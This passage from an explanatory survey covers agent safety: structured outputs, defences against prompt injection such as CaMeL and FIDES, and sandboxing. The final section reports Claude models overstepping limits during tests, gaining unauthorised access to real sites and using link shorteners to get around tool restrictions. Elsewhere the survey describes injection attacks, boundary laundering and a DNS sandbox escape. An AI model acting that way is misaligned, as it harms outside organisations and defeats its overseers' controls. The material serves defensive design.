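The format also prevents ordinary software failures. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) lists the common ones as malformed JSON, missing fields and values of the wrong type, such as a price written as text. The format does not make the content correct, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema". Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found in *The Format Tax* (2026) that constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% in open-weight models, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

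### Required fields and invented values

A required field can lead a model to invent a value when the source contains none. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, then asked how people were reacting. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a sentiment field, it invented one in all 40. It invented no reactions when the schema also offered "insufficient evidence" as a value.

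That option worked much less well for other models. All nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60 to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. But these models had also invented reactions in at least 65% of their prose answers, so the format was not the main cause of their errors. GPT-5.5's results are much clearer evidence of the format's effect.

In every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields and explained why in prose. The answer was honest, but an application expecting JSON would treat it as a crash. If the builder then forces valid output to stop the crashes, the application may instead fail without anyone noticing.

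The type of output field also affects whether the model invents information. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field was free text and it could write "no quote available".

Minimum list lengths cause a related problem, as models pad their lists to reach the minimum. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents with known numbers of items. In one example, a model had to list at least three requests from an email that contained one. It returned the request, a sentence explaining it, and "Thanks, Alan". When documents had fewer items than the minimum, showing the models that minimum raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. Most of the added entries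 were real text from the document, and about half passed a check for whether the entry appeared in the source.

Automatic retries made this worse. Some libraries check the output and, if the list is too short, send the error back to the model for another attempt. With such a retry, the share of padded lists from Qwen3.5-9B rose from 10% to 69%, because the check rejected correct short lists and the model replaced them with wrong ones that passed.

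Few real schemas make this error likely. In a collection of 9,542 schemas, only 0.3% required two or more items in a list of text or objects, though 7.7% required at least one, which an empty document cannot supply. The safest design for the email assistant is to allow an empty list of requests and a delivery date of "not stated", then test whether the chosen model uses these options. In Barali and Paudel's study, telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the padding effect on average, but the models then missed more of the real items.

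### Whether fixed formats harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally hurt reasoning more. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON responses always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before working through the problem. In classification tasks, however, JSON often did as well as prose or better.

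In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells structured generation, objected that the comparison was unfair. He pointed out that one of the prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With a better prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the last-letter test when JSON was enforced and 73% when it was not. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) called the rebuttal very compelling but did not conclude that fixed formats are harmless.

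Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for an output format and enforcing it separately. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced the XML text format, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem. Enforcing JSON did not have this effect, so a builder should test the exact format the product will use.

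In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) went further and proved that enforcement cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same and the format allows the correct answer. Enforcement then divides the correct answer's probability by the value of Z at each step, and since Z is never greater than 1, the probability cannot fall. In the urgency example, if "high" is correct, its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If the correct answer is that nobody can tell, its probability falls from 0.40 to zero. The proof excludes this second case, which is the one Usman tested, so the two results are compatible.

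In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on open-weight models, enforcing the output format worked as well as or better than not enforcing it when the prompt was the same. The small drop in accuracy that Lee and colleagues found may be partly due to a difference in scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted output, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it. The stricter rule is closer to what happens in an application without a recovery step.

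Both studies found that models can reason worse inside a fixed format than they do freely, and that reasoning first can avoid much of the loss. Lee and colleagues had models answer in prose, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) used a similar method to raise a very small model's score on mathematics problems from 15.24% to 39.0%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that lets the model reason freely and enforces the format only for the final answer, which adds just 5 to 20 tokens.

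An email assistant that only sorts messages or copies out dates probably gains little from reasoning before it answers. But if it has to work out a delivery date from several emails, the builder should let the model reason before it fills in the date.

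## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

An email assistant has to read strangers' mail and send replies, so its builder can't make it safe just by removing tools. The builder can instead let the assistant read hostile text but prevent that text from controlling what the assistant does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current types of model can meet this requirement. An agent built for one job can come much closer if its builder gives up some tasks, and they describe six design patterns for building such agents.

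### Six patterns, from strict to flexible

The strictest pattern is the action selector, which uses the model only to turn a request into one of a fixed set of commands, such as fetching a link to a customer's last order. The result goes to the user without passing back through the model. Because the model never reads outside data, a hostile email cannot influence it. A hostile request can still make the model select the wrong command, but only from the builder's list. The assistant cannot do anything the builder did not foresee, and it cannot summarise a document, because the model would have to read it.

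In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the list has two calls: read today's calendar, then write an email to John Doe's address. The model uses the calendar to write the email, so text planted in a calendar event can change the body in any way, but it cannot add a call or change the recipient. The pattern does not work for tasks whose next step depends on what the model finds, such as dealing with requests that came in overnight.

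Map-reduce gives each outside document to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or a model that sees only those answers, then combines them. Suppose a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model checks each file and answers whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a fake invoice sent to accounts this way, but could also have got a file sent there by submitting a real invoice. The fake cannot change how the assistant treats any other file. This pattern does not fit tasks that require reading several documents together.

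Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model reads the user's request, plans and calls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its output goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without access to the contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when the call runs. Hostile text can still corrupt that value, for example by causing the quarantined model to return a different email address. The privileged model also cannot choose its next step based on a document's contents unless the builder lets the quarantined model return a tightly restricted answer to it.

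Code-then-execute replaces the list of calls with a complete program, which can contain conditions, loops and calls to quarantined models. This helps when the number of emails to send is not known in advance, such as when a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday. As with the dual LLM pattern, only the quarantined models read untrusted text, but that text can still alter the contents of a message. The agent cannot handle a situation that the program does not cover.

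Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt, which may be malicious or may include text pasted from a website. The model first turns the prompt into, say, a database query. The software then deletes the prompt, so the model writes its answer from the query's results alone. A customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount can affect which offers it looks up, but not how it words the quote. The chatbot also can't answer any part of a legitimate question that the query left out.

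### One file-search assistant, five designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten products, including an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. A user might ask it to move every tax-related PDF into one folder when an attacker controls the name or contents of at least one file.

| Design | What the user can do | What a hostile file can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model with full access to the command line | Any task, though an honest mistake could delete many files | Make the assistant run any command |
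| The same, with the user approving each command | Any task, after many requests that a non-expert cannot judge | Disguise a harmful command as a harmless one |
| Action selector | Only what the builder's commands cover, with little search by meaning | Nothing, because the model never reads a file |
| Plan-then-execute | Tasks whose commands do not depend on earlier results | Turn permitted commands to harmful ends, such as copying sensitive files to a public drive |
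| Map-reduce or dual LLM | Tasks that divide into one restricted question per file | Get itself moved to the wrong place |

Plan-then-execute protects this assistant less well than the schedule email. The email plan fixes the recipient, but a plan to "find" and "move" files leaves open which files to move and where. A builder therefore has to consider how much damage a permitted command could do with the worst possible inputs. Asking one restricted question per file protects this assistant better because a hostile file can influence only the answer about itself.

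In nine of the ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a remaining weakness in at least one design that uses a pattern. The exception is a booking assistant, but they do not assess the security of its pattern-based design. A hotel's description could presumably still sway the model that rates the hotel. The weaknesses vary in seriousness. A product review can exaggerate the product's merits, but any reviewer can already do that. In the email assistant, the quarantined model might still hide secrets in a draft reply. A chatbot that uses medicine leaflets to answer questions might not highlight warnings about who should not take a drug.

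To keep untrusted text from choosing actions, a medical chatbot can be designed to summarize the patient's symptoms in fixed fields with no free text, but a patient can still report false symptoms.

### How CaMeL handles "send today's schedule to my boss"

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed two years earlier. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Instructions planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan is correct.

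CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by labelling every piece of data and checking the labels before each tool call. The request to send John Doe today's schedule would go through these steps:

1. The planner, a privileged model, reads the request but no calendar data. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: read today's calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and email the result to John Doe's address.
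2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the calendar tool and stores the entries in a variable.
3. The interpreter labels the variable with the sources of the data and the people who may read it.
4. The quarantined model turns the entries into a readable schedule. The interpreter stores this text in a new variable and carries the labels over, because the text came from the calendar.
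5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the policy allows email only to trusted recipients. The planner wrote John Doe's address into the program before the assistant read any outside text, so the email goes out. If the program had extracted the address from a calendar entry instead, the label would show an untrusted source, and the assistant could ask the user to approve the message. A policy can also check the list of permitted readers. If today's calendar includes a medical appointment that only the user may read, such a policy would stop the assistant from sending any of the schedule, even though the user asked it to.

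This division of work can also improve privacy. The planner needs a capable model, which the user will probably rent from a large company, but that model receives only the request. Willison points out that a smaller model on the user's own computer could do the quarantined work, so the planner's provider would never see the calendar.

The loss of usefulness was fairly small. In the developers' AgentDojo results, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks and an undefended agent solved 84%. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues criticise this kind of comparison as uneven, and it probably overstates the loss for a company whose agent would otherwise ask for approvals. CaMeL's developers also found that the system can leak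 information indirectly, for instance through whether the program hits an error.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible states and searches that map for a path that breaks a rule. Suppose a company's security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, the check finds the path that breaks this rule and describes it to the planner, which can then repair the program. The method can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens. However, it simplifies loops, which may cause it to block some safe programs.

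### How labels combine in FIDES

A program written in advance cannot react to surprises. FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the planner choose one step at a time and uses labels to limit what it may do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If the assistant produces a text z from two sources, x and y, the labels combine as follows:

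- z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted
- readers of z = readers of x ∩ readers of y

The symbol ∩ means the people in both sets. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one email, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Mixing sources can therefore only make the labels stricter.

FIDES then applies two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if it decided to do so without reading untrusted data. It may send data only to people permitted to read it. In the AgentDojo tests, tools that send data out had to satisfy only one of the two rules, so the user could still deliberately share something private.

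In a simple agent with these rules, one untrusted email would block every later consequential action, because the model's input would contain the email from then on. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can forward the variable or have a quarantined model summarise it, and the planner's own input stays trusted. If the planner opens the variable, its input becomes untrusted, and the first rule blocks any consequential action it chooses afterwards.

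Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email contains. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner has a quarantined model check whether any email contains a request, and allows only a yes or no answer. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. The yes or no answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, so a builder might reasonably let the planner act on it. If the planner read free text instead, it would be blocked from adding the calendar entry.

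Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo evaluation because few of its tasks needed them. In their tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. They did not count attacks that changed only the wording of a message, so the messages could still have been inaccurate.

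The checks reduced task completion considerably, even when there was no attack:

| AgentDojo environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaks. The checks therefore don't lower the basic agent's score in travel, whereas GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. A better model would help less in banking, because many tasks there tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

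In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was in a variable that the agent never opened, so it judged the transaction by the amount alone and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, but an agent that decides without reading all the evidence could also make the wrong choice.

### One endorsement in place of ten approvals

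The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies that apply to its tools, so it sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily, and its next action is then blocked. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to fix this. Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next.

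Prudentia also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. Her endorsement changes the data's label to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each require a restricted action. If the assistant opens the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve each action separately. If she endorses the email first, the assistant can carry out all ten without asking again. When no restricted action will follow, the planner can skip the endorsement.

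With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human intervention (the TCR@0 measure), compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it reduced interventions from 36.8 to 19.2 but completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% against 75.7%. On WASP, a benchmark that uses imitations of GitLab and Reddit, it needed no interventions and no attack succeeded. However, the WASP tasks involved only posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading anything a stranger wrote.

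Endorsement replaces many approvals with one, so a single oversight can do more harm. If the ten-item email also contains a hostile eleventh instruction that the user overlooks, her endorsement covers that too, and Prudentia will not prompt her about it again. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work. They decided against an equivalent shortcut for private data because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

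### Adding checks to an existing agent

CaMeL and FIDES require a builder to reorganise the agent, but Progent can work as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. Progent checks each call's name and arguments deterministically, but hostile text might influence the language model that writes the rules. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adapted attack at that model.

Their replication used the model Qwen2.5-7B and covered only eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2% overall, but results varied widely by environment. It fell from 58.3% to 10.8% in Slack and from 19.0% to 1.9% in banking. In the office workspace it was zero even without Progent, apparently because the model kept answering the user's question and ignored the injected instructions. Task completion under attack did not change in banking but fell by more than half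 in Slack, from 47.5% to 20.8%. Progent's developers report a larger security gain on AgentDojo, with attack success falling from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Progent does not track where an argument came from. If its rules allow the assistant to pay a certain supplier up to a set limit, an amount from a hostile email passes the same check as an amount from the user. CaMeL's labels would distinguish the two, but only if the builder had written a policy that used them.

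### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent works with ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. It is harder to protect than an email assistant because the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The agent also normally looks at the screen before every step, so any web page it visits can influence its next action.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches in advance for many possible screens. At each step, the program queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible, and chooses between these branches. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, whereas CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo had about 5 and 4.

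The protected agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. This figure is generous because the agent had five attempts at each of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, and a task counted as solved if any attempt worked. On a single attempt, the agent solved 28.4% of them. A smaller open-weight model solved 51 tasks on one attempt with protection, compared with 60 without it. Its apparent 19% improvement with protection was measured over three attempts. A product that can't tell which of several attempts succeeded will get results closer to the single-attempt ones.

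A version based on FIDES performed about as well over five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because the planner had to process the whole history again at every step. The CaMeL version, which plans once, used 1.88 times as many.

A fixed program prevents hostile text from adding actions, but false information on the screen can still send the agent down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a page might imitate a routine element that the program is designed to handle, leading the agent to click through to an attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first one's findings, but their attacks got past both checks. Making the checks stricter also blocked more harmless actions. Labels help less here than with email, because a policy cannot determine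 a click's effect from its coordinates.

### False content and rules that someone must maintain

All of these designs can carry out the right action with the wrong content. In the schedule example, a hostile calendar event could move a meeting from three o'clock to five, and CaMeL would send the false schedule to the right person. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could also require trusted contents, but the assistant then couldn't send summaries of ordinary mail. Showing the original entries beside the summary would at least let the user compare them.

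The builder must also write policies. Willison quotes a limitation stated in the CaMeL paper, that users must specify and maintain security policies. He doubts that most people could do this well, because he has struggled with such settings himself despite two decades in application security. If the policies are too strict, the assistant will constantly ask for approval, and approval fatigue may undo the benefit. Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

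Labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems usually label the user's own text as trusted, even when it includes a hostile passage she pasted into the chat. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted when its label is forgotten. A builder should reverse that default, so that a forgotten label causes an unnecessary approval request instead of a silent leak. Labelling was easier in the AgentDojo test than it would be in a real product, because Costa and colleagues could mark a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The builder of an email assistant has no such list of attacks.

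CaMeL needs more detailed tool documentation than an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent can call a calendar tool, look at the result and work out its structure. CaMeL's planner must write the code that processes the result before anyone has seen that result, so the tool's description has to specify every field in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these descriptions to two benchmarks before CaMeL performed reasonably well. They consider this a modest, one-time task for a given set of tools. It is probably a bigger, recurring task for a company whose suppliers change their tools without notice, since an outdated description could break a program that used to work.

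### When one agent trusts another's report

Large applications often divide work among agents. An orchestrator takes the user's request and gives parts of it to sub-agents, each of which treats the orchestrator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the whole system can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects every agent in it.

Researchers built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to use Slack to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator handled the text as untrusted data and followed their original programs. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the entire message as a trusted request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague, but it also emailed the applicants'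 details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text loses its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some legitimate request will cause one agent to put that data into another's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, such as looking something up and passing on the result.

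Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One part contains instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the interpreter blocks the call if any of this text came from a tool. The other part contains data in variables, which keep their labels and which the planner can use but not see. The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering caused every successful attack when CaMeL ran on each agent separately, even though the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit it. An attacker who knew how the agents communicated might do considerably better.

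Most of the loss in usefulness came from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. More capable planners seem to be better at writing a program in advance, though the trend was not perfectly consistent across models. The solution only covers systems where each sub-agent has a single parent. Systems whose agents share a memory or message each other freely would need further work.

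Most failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result, when the program could no longer be changed. In others, a sub-agent could not find the requested data and returned something similar, such as readings from a different period, and the orchestrator's program used it without detecting the mismatch. An email assistant might similarly send John Doe yesterday's schedule, with no attacker involved. The builder can guard against this by requiring each sub-agent to return the date it used in a separate field, and having the program compare that date with the requested one before sending anything.

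## Confining code, files and network access

Policies on tool calls work best when each tool does one thing. A builder can write a sensible rule for sending email, but a tool that runs code can do almost anything the computer allows. Nobody can reliably tell what a program will do from the command that starts it. Even an email assistant may need such a tool to turn a supplier's spreadsheet of delivery dates into calendar entries. The builder can limit which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach, instead of judging each command.

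*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for confining coding agents, points out that an agent needs network access, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that it can do harm through each. It downloads software over the network, but data can leave the same way. If it can read an access key, it can send that key to someone else. The work it hands back may include changes that nobody has reviewed, such as edits to scripts that run automatically the next time someone uploads code.

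### How sandboxes, containers and virtual machines work

The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network, so it can refuse them. Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines differ mainly in how much of the computer the confined code shares with everything else.

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel applies to one program and to any programs it starts. If the program tries to write outside its permitted folder, the kernel blocks it. The program runs on the user's ordinary system, so it starts almost immediately and can use the software already installed there. Claude Code uses this kind of sandbox, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

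A container gives the code its own view of the system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the Linux features involved, including namespaces, which give a group of programs their own process list, network and file locations. The container still shares the host computer's kernel, so a flaw there may let the code escape. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), containers made with Docker are the most common way to isolate an agent's code. The software creates a fresh container for each task and destroys it afterwards.

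A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host, so code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Virtual machines usually take longer to start than containers, though one commercial service, E2B, starts small ones in under 200 milliseconds. They can also make it harder to use the computer's hardware. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes containers as the weaker boundary. Its system uses them only when the user and the agent both need the graphics processor, because giving a virtual machine access to it would be too much trouble.

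Even a strong boundary protects only against actions that have to cross it. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic warns that the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic advises people who leave the agent unattended to put the whole program inside a boundary. A network filter can also have gaps. *Tracekit Box* cites OpenAI's September 2026 report of a research agent that reached an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. The agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, which the filter did not cover.

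### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. If the email assistant's code can read the whole disk and has an open network connection, it can send the user's private keys to a stranger. Blocking only the network doesn't solve this, because code that can change any file can edit one that another program trusts, such as a script that runs when the user logs in. That script would then run outside the sandbox with full network access.

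The usual way to limit network access is to remove the code's direct connection and send all its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes requests on. The proxy checks each address against an allowlist of permitted destinations. Claude Code's proxy can also prompt the user about an address that isn't on the list.

A proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for connecting to the proxy. When the agent tries to upload code to GitHub, the proxy checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch (a branch is a separate line of changes within the project). It then attaches the real GitHub token, which stays outside the sandbox.

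Even with both limits in place, the code can damage any file it is allowed to change and send data to any address it is allowed to contact. Anthropic notes that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox, so a company that is not allowed to share a document with the provider has to keep it away from the agent.

### Three Anthropic products compared

Anthropic's May 2026 account compares the boundaries of Claude Code, Claude Cowork and code execution in its chat service, claude.ai. Willison (2026) welcomed the account because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust the sandboxes.

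| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What the code can reach | Temporary files for one session | Files on the computer, with changes allowed only in the project folder; no network by default | The folder the user selects, Claude's settings folder and approved addresses |
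| Cost in speed | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |
| What it asks of the user | Nothing | Judging commands that need permission | Choosing the folder and any connected services |

The claude.ai container mainly protects Anthropic's servers, and its customers from one another, because none of the code runs on the user's computer. The drawbacks are that the agent can't work on files on that computer, and its workspace disappears when the session ends.

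At launch, Claude Code could read a developer's files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. In Anthropic's internal use, these permission requests fell by 84% after the company added a sandbox. That figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't establish that Claude Code took fewer harmful actions or that people read the remaining requests more carefully.

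Anthropic judged that developers could usually evaluate a command before approving it but that office workers could not, so Cowork's boundary has to work without their help. The design still relies slightly on the user, although Anthropic lists no such reliance, because she chooses which folder to share. The virtual machine can't protect her tax records from the agent if she shares the folder that contains them. She can limit the possible damage by making a folder read-only, or by letting the agent edit files but not delete them. The software also has to follow any shortcut to its target before checking permission, because a shortcut inside an approved folder may lead to a file outside it.

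### Four failures and what their fixes cost

Cowork's allowlist blocked unknown addresses, but a user's documents could still leave through Anthropic's own address, as the outside researcher's upload showed. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as granting access to every function at that address. Similarly, a builder who allows a file-sharing site so an assistant can download price lists has probably allowed uploads too.

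Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, which accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. It is more custom software to maintain, and Anthropic found that its custom parts failed while the established hypervisors and sandboxing tools did not. The proxy also protects only one service, so a company that allows other sites has to restrict their functions separately. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

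The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from customers' security software. The event logs that administrators can export only partly fix this, because they arrive after the activity and may lack detail. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that the export omits prompts and tool names by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the company's audit logs don't cover Cowork activity. Collecting fuller records would bring back the privacy risk of stored transcripts.

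Anthropic at first ran all of Cowork inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, which is the software that sends text to the model and carries out its tool calls. This was the strictest arrangement because no program outside the machine could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside the machine and kept code execution inside. If the machine fails, the agent can't run code, but it can still talk to the user, read files and fetch web pages.

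Anthropic says this change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code. That is true of the code, but the agent's file tools and web requests now run directly on the user's computer, where ordinary application software checks their permissions. A mistake in that software could expose files that the hypervisor used to protect. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators can switch these servers off, but employees then lose whatever they used the servers for.

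Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings first. Those settings could include commands, so opening a stranger's project could run the stranger's code before the user had agreed. Anthropic received three reports of problems of this sort between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed Claude Code to ignore project settings until the user accepts. This also delays legitimate settings, and the protection ends when the user accepts, which they may do without checking what the settings do.

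If confined code can edit a settings file, it can add a command that will run outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's sandbox software blocks changes to several such files. On Linux, however, the software lists the files to block only when it starts, so it doesn't protect settings files in projects that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic tells users that after an unattended run they should review what the agent could write to, which takes up some of the time they saved by not supervising it.

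### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

A boundary can be missing even when everyone believes it is there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

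Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the configuration alone. The false instruction may have made things worse, because a model told it is offline may treat a real website as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

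A wider review of transcripts then revealed less serious behaviour, which Anthropic described on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

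In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The report doesn't give enough information to calculate how often this happens. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that it leaves out the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

The nearest available figure comes from different tests, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which is no longer its standard practice. The model was attempting a hacking challenge with its cybersecurity safeguards switched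 off, so the rate for an ordinary office assistant is probably much lower.

In response to the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo writes that the tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

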